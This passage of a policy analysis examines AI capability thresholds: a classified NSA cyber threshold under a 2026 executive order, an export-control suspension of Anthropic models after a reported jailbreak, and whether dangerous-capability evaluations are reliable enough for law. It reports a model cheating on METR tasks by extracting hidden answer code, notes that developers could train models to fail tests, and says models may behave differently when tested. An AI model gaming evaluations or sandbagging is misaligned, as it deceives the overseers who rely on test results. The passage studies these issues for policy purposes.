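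California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review the capability thresholds developers have chosen.

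## The US federal government's classified cyber threshold

The three state laws let developers choose the threshold, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns that choice to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The director decides how skilled at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't require developers to take part. But ten days after it was signed, a different federal order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and OpenAI soon limited a release at the government's request. These events raise the question of how voluntary the arrangement is in practice.

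### What section 3 provides

The Trump administration had generally resisted new rules on AI. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change in approach to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Section 3(a) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers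 "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored.

Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

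The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, though some summaries describe it as a wait before public release. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could supply banks and power companies by 31 March, and the order doesn't specify how much longer the public would wait. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

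Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement, either an existing one, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The order meets the first condition for a binding capability threshold because a public official sets the threshold. As written, it also meets the second, because cyber benchmarks measure what a model can do. It fails the fourth because a developer can ignore the entire process without penalty.

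The NSA's threshold also fails the third condition, because a developer whose model crosses it has no duty to secure, restrict or withhold the model. If Congress made section 3(b) compulsory and changed nothing else, a developer would have to let the government test the model and help choose its early users, but could then release it to everyone, however good it was at breaking into networks.

Later reports raise some doubt about the second condition too. The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not describe its contents. Sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

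If that is right, the working definition is looser than the order suggests. As with the EU's high-impact capabilities, the standard changes as the most advanced models improve, and whether a model is closed-source depends on how its developer distributes it. An open model with the same hacking skill would be exempt, even though its developer could never recall the published weights. The NSA may use a precise score to apply these phrases, but outsiders cannot know.

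### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was available to the public, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group. On the afternoon of 12 June, days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about both models, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

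The letter ordered Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

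The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a certain body of code and fix any flaws. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and that their warnings prompted the order.

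Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's side of the technical argument is not public.

According to Anthropic, though, the government was reacting to a weakness in the safeguards, not to a measured level of capability. The NSA's threshold probably did not trigger the reaction, because the agencies had until August to develop it.

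### The legal authority for the suspension

The Commerce Department relied on its export control powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The rule was an odd choice because the order covered foreigners from every country and the letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use.

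A more basic problem is that using a chatbot may not count as receiving an export at all. The export rules treat a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

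The government could answer that rivals with access can distil the model and so eventually obtain the technology. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. A lawsuit that challenged the order on 23 June made similar objections.

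The withdrawn AI diffusion rule would have created an export category for model weights. Without that category, the department had to apply rules written for other purposes.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also promised designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. After a 19-day shutdown, Anthropic was therefore offering more of the access that the executive order describes as voluntary.

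Unlike the executive order, the June letter had legal force, since a company that defies the export rules can face penalties. But it didn't state a level of capability, so another developer couldn't tell from it what its own models must not do. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model has the same weakness.

Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order was none of these.

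### Whether developers can refuse

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes all three statements.

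The government has therefore delayed at least one general release and interrupted another. By mid-July, officials were also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. It also says the June letter starkly contradicts the promise in section 3(c).

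The contradiction is less clear in law, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without breaching the president's order, even though he had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier. This distinction would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

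Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) made a similar claim more recently in the newsletter Transformer. Their 4 December article, *The strongest AI bills yet*, says in passing that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before a release, would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. They seem to mean the practice in which a leading company shows officials its model before launch, limits the launch if they ask, and waits for their agreement before going further.

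That description fits what happened with GPT-5.6 reasonably well, but the evidence for a settled system is weaker, because the two best-documented cases both began in June, before the framework existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed other models, but both describe those delays as their own decisions. OpenAI would not have broken any known rule by releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, whereas a company that went ahead without a licence required by the MONITOR Act would break the law.

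The risk to a developer depends partly on the courts. Just Security predicted that they would block any attempt at a permit system without plausible statutory backing. But a company could lose weeks of sales before it won a case, and its lead over competitors may be only a few months. Most companies would probably accept a short delay rather than risk losing in court.

The government is also a large customer. After Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its models, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has fought that label in court. Around the same time, officials proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI tools they buy without restriction, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that a national security memorandum from June adds provisions on control over vendors and accountability under contracts.

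This gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but these disputes concern how agencies may use a model after they buy it. None of the measures appears to make a contract depend on joining the review framework or on a model's cyber score. An agency could add such a condition, but it would bind only companies that wanted federal work.

If the NSA director designates a new model and its developer declines the review, Section 3 gives the government no way to respond. The Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter, which would require the developer to cut off its foreign users. If the department did this every time a developer declined, developers would come to treat the NSA's designation as binding.

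They would still have trouble predicting whether a model would be designated, and each letter would rest on a disputed reading of the export rules. There is also no public sign that the department has adopted such a policy. For now, the federal government cannot directly enforce its threshold, but it has a separate power to restrict models without reference to that threshold.

### Secrecy and the case for it

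The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, but the White House has kept the whole framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models were included or the names of the trusted partners. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

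Officials don't appear to have publicly defended the secrecy in detail, but some of the arguments for it are easy to infer. A published cyber benchmark could show foreign hackers which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most and reveal flaws in the systems that the test copies. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical detail should remain classified, but argues that the government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. She notes that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that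 lead to a review, so that a developer could predict before the end of a training run whether its model would face one.

Her comparison is helpful but not exact. Anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but a threshold like "can take over a corporate network" means little until somebody specifies the network and the number of attempts. A public description of the threshold would therefore leave developers guessing about models close to it, though it would still tell them much more than they know now.

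The security argument is weaker for the rest of the framework, because a foreign hacker would learn little from a deadline or an appeals process. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and annual statistics on the models reviewed. With GPT-5.6, the public could not tell when the review period had started or what would have happened when it ran out.

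Secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published, and that only the big companies had read them. Open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview. The reported exemption for open models would reduce the harm to them, but a small company with a closed model would have to plan its release without knowing the rules its larger rivals had seen.

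The Center for American Progress raises the possibility of abuse. Officials could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, or give one political party's national committee early access and refuse the other. These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse under the present arrangement. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

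Classification does not remove every security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems will now hold sensitive details about many advanced models, which makes those systems a target.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed an accord on how the companies should control their own models. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

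Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls, including controls to ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

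If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. The White House calls those standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. None of the announced commitments sets a level of capability at which a company must restrict a model.

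The accord is now partly the responsibility of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and will help run a working group on the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

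Its leaders have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which California's definition might miss. Stan doesn't describe a penalty for companies that fail to report, although after June a developer might worry about an export control letter.

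The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and the task force could recommend by then that the NSA's threshold become compulsory. Congress would probably have to grant the authority to make it compulsory, which several pending bills would do.

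## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured well enough for a legal test

If Congress made the NSA's cyber threshold compulsory, a developer that had to withhold a model could ask a court whether the government had measured it properly. This is the source of a serious argument against writing capability thresholds into law:

1. A legal threshold needs a repeatable measurement, so that competent testers who examine the same model reach the same verdict.
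2. Present tests of dangerous capabilities do not provide one.
3. Capability thresholds therefore cannot yet be law.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a rule with heavy penalties, but the second is only partly true. Tests can now identify some models as clearly capable of hacking, but tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or automate AI research are much less conclusive.

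### How the set-up changes the score

A model needs software, known as a harness, to pass it information and carry out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, but tests of weapons or hacking skills need a harness too.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model can retain information only by writing it in visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. A law that restricted models scoring above 80% would therefore cover Astra only if it was tested with the Provider Adapter.

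In the standard harness, scores also depended heavily on how much reasoning testers allowed, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. In the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7%.

OpenAI had already seen this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and compressing conversations raised its score. Journalists later compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake, and a court could easily make it too.

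ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, but a safety threshold should depend more on what a well-equipped model can do, since attackers will not limit themselves to a minimal harness.

The results of dangerous-capability tests also depend on how long a model is allowed to work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, normally limits each of its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

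A regulator can make test results repeatable by fixing the harness, the token limit and the tools. But any fixed set-up may understate what the model could do in a better one, and this problem is harder to solve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What counts as a success

Testers must also decide how to score a model that breaks the rules. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

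When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
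| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. This choice is less obvious for a cyber threshold, because a model that breaks into its own test to steal the answers has shown some of the skill the threshold is supposed to detect.

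METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in capabilities. This expert judgment is reasonable, but another tester could not have reproduced it from the time horizon alone. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, and METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

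The human times behind these estimates are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the rate at which time horizons double changes by less than 10% under different assumptions. But if METR's estimates of human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be as low as about 4 hours or as high as 23. This is one blogger's analysis, but the uncertainty matters to lawmakers because a legal threshold depends on the level a particular model has reached, not on the trend.

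### Three successes in ten attempts

Some uncertainty comes from running a test too few times. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a model must complete the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use in their proposal. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

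Suppose a law restricts any model that can complete this attack at least half the time. The early version seems to be below the threshold and the later one above it, but ten attempts are too few to be confident about either.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. If p is the true rate, the probability of exactly k successes in n independent attempts is:

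P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which three or fewer would. For 6 successes, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Both intervals include the 50% threshold, so neither result shows which side of it the model is on.

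The two results do not establish that the later version was better at this attack, because a gap at least this large could arise by chance about a quarter of the time if both versions were equally good. AISI had other evidence of improvement, including that the later version was the first model to solve a second network, Cooling Tower.

More attempts narrow the interval, as this table shows for models that keep succeeding at the same rates.

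| Attempts | Interval at 30% success | Interval at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–65% | 26–88% |
| 50 | 18–45% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 21–40% | 49.7–69.7% |
| 200 | 24–37% | 53–67% |

Fifty attempts would be enough to place the weaker model below the threshold. The stronger model would need more than 100, because its success rate is closer to 50%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts, so if a model is very close to the threshold, the regulator might not be able to afford enough attempts to tell which side it is on.

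A legislature could base the rule on the test result instead of an estimate of the true success rate, as in the invented statute that locks down any model with at least three successes in ten. Every test would produce a definite verdict, but luck would decide the close cases. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have at least three successes in only 62% of tests. If its developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model would avoid the lockdown about three-quarters of the time.

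Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the network in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. The invented statute would have restricted the model based on the later figure but not the earlier one.

More runs are affordable for this kind of test. On a harder network, AISI's median cost for a successful run was $168 with one model and $429 with another. If failed runs cost about the same, 200 runs would cost between $34,000 and $86,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Testers could also do many runs at once.

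Repeating the test on one network only shows more precisely how a model performs on that network. A model might do very well on one network because it can exploit a particular weakness there, then fail on another. AISI's estimates for its hardest standalone hacking tasks are similarly limited because they depend on just six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. A reliable legal test would need a variety of networks as well as many attempts.

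### Results that are clear despite the noise

The harder network, Zero Energy, produced a much less ambiguous result in December 2026. AISI had not planted a route for the model to find, as it had in earlier networks. The network had three administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research domain.

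Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the Astra models' success rates are about 74–100% and 72–100%. A law that set its threshold at success in half of attempts could therefore classify both Astra models with confidence after about a dozen runs each.

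This is strong evidence against the claim that no current test is reliable enough. When a model is far above or below the threshold, even a fairly small test can show clearly which side it is on.

The test may also not measure the right thing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. The network had no human defenders and, unlike most real companies' networks, was entirely on-premises.

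If a regulator had restricted Astra because of this test, OpenAI could have objected that the models started closer to their target than the designers intended. That objection would have had some force if the legal threshold required a break-in from outside, but less if the threshold covered taking over a network after gaining entry. AISI plans to test both starting positions.

Other features of the test probably made the models look less capable than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI says better software, larger budgets or a human operator could each improve the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models' safeguards were off, so the public versions would not behave the same way.

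Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the network's design, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. That is probably enough reason to restrict access to such a model, even though nobody knows what proportion of networks it could compromise.

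### When models outgrow a test

AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. No model had solved another test, The Last Ones, until April. If tests become obsolete within months, a legislature that takes years to pass or amend a law may seem unable to keep up.

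A test that every new model passes is a bigger problem for researchers who track progress than for a law with a fixed threshold. Suppose a legislature decides that a developer must lock down any model able to take over a small, undefended network. A test for that ability remains useful after every new model passes it, because those models are still dangerous in the way the legislature had in mind.

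An easy test cannot establish whether a model has crossed a higher threshold. If a law reserved its strictest duties for models able to defeat an active security team, perfect scores on an undefended network would not show which models qualified. A regulator would have to keep building harder tests for its upper levels, and models might sometimes reach a new level before the test for it was ready.

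Test results can also go out of date. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions of the model, and the later version kept the same product name. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an assessment's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each assessment state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore shouldn't protect its developer indefinitely, especially after further training.

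### The difficulty with biology

Biological thresholds usually concern how much a model helps a person, so the most direct test requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented much of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results.

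About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without AI. Too few people succeeded in either group for this comparison to be very informative. The researchers also pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

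This trial could not have shown whether the models had crossed a legal threshold set at a doubling of novices' success rate. Detecting an increase in that rate from 5% to 10% with the customary 80% probability would take roughly 430 people in each group. A regulator could not repeat such a trial before every major release, and newer models had already replaced those tested by the time the results appeared.

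Written tests are much quicker, but it is uncertain how well they predict results in the laboratory. The researchers note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet their trial found no clear benefit for novices. A written test may accurately measure what a model knows but give little indication of whether an untrained person could use that knowledge. That mid-2025 result is also not good evidence that today's models are safe.

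A legislature could set the threshold on the written test and accept that the score is only a rough indication of danger. The measurement would be repeatable, but the law would restrict models for answering questions correctly, and a developer could fairly object that nobody had shown that its model helps a novice.

### The difficulty with AI research

The threshold for automated AI research is perhaps the hardest to test, because it requires measuring a whole company's rate of progress. Anthropic's own threshold is twice the normal rate, which fell within the interval from METR's study of the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered a wider range, 1.3 to 3, plausible.

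An earlier system card gave 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the baseline years may also have been unusually slow.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, nevertheless thought the company had already crossed its threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic reached the same conclusion soon afterwards. A court would have trouble using evidence like this to enforce a duty that began at exactly twice the normal rate.

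Tests of individual models have not solved the measurement problem. METR (2026) had ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used five tasks. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

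METR's newer tests include work that requires judgment, such as designing evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models therefore look much less capable on open-ended research than on coding problems with answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate how well AI performs real research tasks inside companies. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

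### How other fields regulate uncertain dangers

The conclusion that thresholds cannot yet be law also assumes that regulators need precise measurements before they act. Other fields often regulate without them.

Toxicologists commonly set the safe daily intake of a food additive at one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. This safety margin allows for differences between animals and people, and between one person and another. A legislature worried about models that can take over a network half the time could add a similar margin by setting its threshold at two successes in ten attempts. The test would then catch a model with a true success rate of 50% about 99% of the time, but it would also catch a model with a true rate of only 10% about a quarter of the time.

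Regulators can also act before they know the answer. In March 2019, aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, long before investigators finished establishing the causes. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. In the example, a conservative rule would restrict a model unless its entire interval was below 50%. To avoid restriction, the model could succeed at most once in ten attempts, or at most 39 times in 100.

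A third method is to put the burden of proof on the developer, which could improve the evidence. Drug companies already have to show that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it. A developer that had to show its model was below a threshold would have a reason to pay for those 100 attempts. If the regulator had to prove that the model was above the threshold, the developer would benefit from a small, inconclusive test.

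These comparisons have limits. Toxicologists and aviation engineers have decades of data on how test results relate to harm, whereas Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly. A safety margin that allows for bad luck in ten attempts might also be far too small to cover a new harness that raises a model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

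For cyberattacks, a developer could realistically meet the burden of proof by running more tests on more networks. For biology, it might need a trial with hundreds of novices for every new model. Requiring the developer to produce that evidence before release would work almost like a ban, but the threshold would hardly ever apply if the regulator had to produce it.

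## Why legislators left the line to developers, and whether they should have

The difficulty of measuring capabilities only partly explains why state laws leave thresholds to developers. In early 2024, California's legislature was considering a bill that defined dangerous capabilities in statute. By September 2025 it had passed SB 53, which requires developers to describe their own thresholds, and New York and Illinois later took the same approach. Officials mostly cited gaps in the evidence and the speed of AI progress. Those are reasons to wait before setting an official threshold, but they don't show that developers should keep the decision permanently.

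### From SB 1047 to SB 53

An early version of SB 1047 came closer to a binding capability threshold than the law California eventually passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 text defined a "hazardous capability" as one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as the use of a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model qualified even if it showed the capability only after outside experts had modified it.

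Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out such a capability, with a margin for safety. If it could, it certified this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model, include a way to shut it down, test it after training and add safeguards before release. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

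The bill therefore tied enforceable duties to what a model could do. Its weakness was that it didn't say how much easier counted as "significantly" easier, or name a test. The developer would have made the first judgment, although an unreasonable one would not have protected it. In a dispute, a court would have had to decide the level.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a bill organised around "critical harm" instead of hazardous capabilities. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept that approach. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable disasters, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. A nine-member board would have approved yearly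 updates to the bill's compute thresholds, but the bill no longer contained a capability threshold.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

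The first objection is an argument for capability thresholds, since they would cover a small but dangerous model. The second counts somewhat against them, because they would also restrict a model regardless of how most customers use it. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that any rules needed to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology. He did not argue that developers should decide how much capability is too much.

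On the day of the veto, Governor Newsom announced that leading AI experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts' report, by Bommasani and colleagues, starts from an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may impose useless rules, while one that waits may act too late. They wanted policy to produce better evidence in the meantime. They argued that developers know the most about their models, so the state should make developers disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify".

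The emphasis on verification comes from the history of industries that concealed their own research. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly casting doubt on it. Exxon's scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies have the same motives.

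They were also more open to official thresholds than SB 53 might suggest. They thought developers' frameworks could lead to agreement on which risks to track and how to test for them, and they wanted governments to build the infrastructure that evaluation-based thresholds would need. Until then, the state could rely on developers.

As late as July 2025, the draft of SB 53 did not require developers to describe thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that requirement (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The committee reasoned that leading developers already used thresholds and that outside experts could test models against them. It also wanted developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain thresholds, and to undergo annual audits from 2030. The final law requires neither.

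### Lobbying, China and federal preemption

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed SB 1047. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Governor Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

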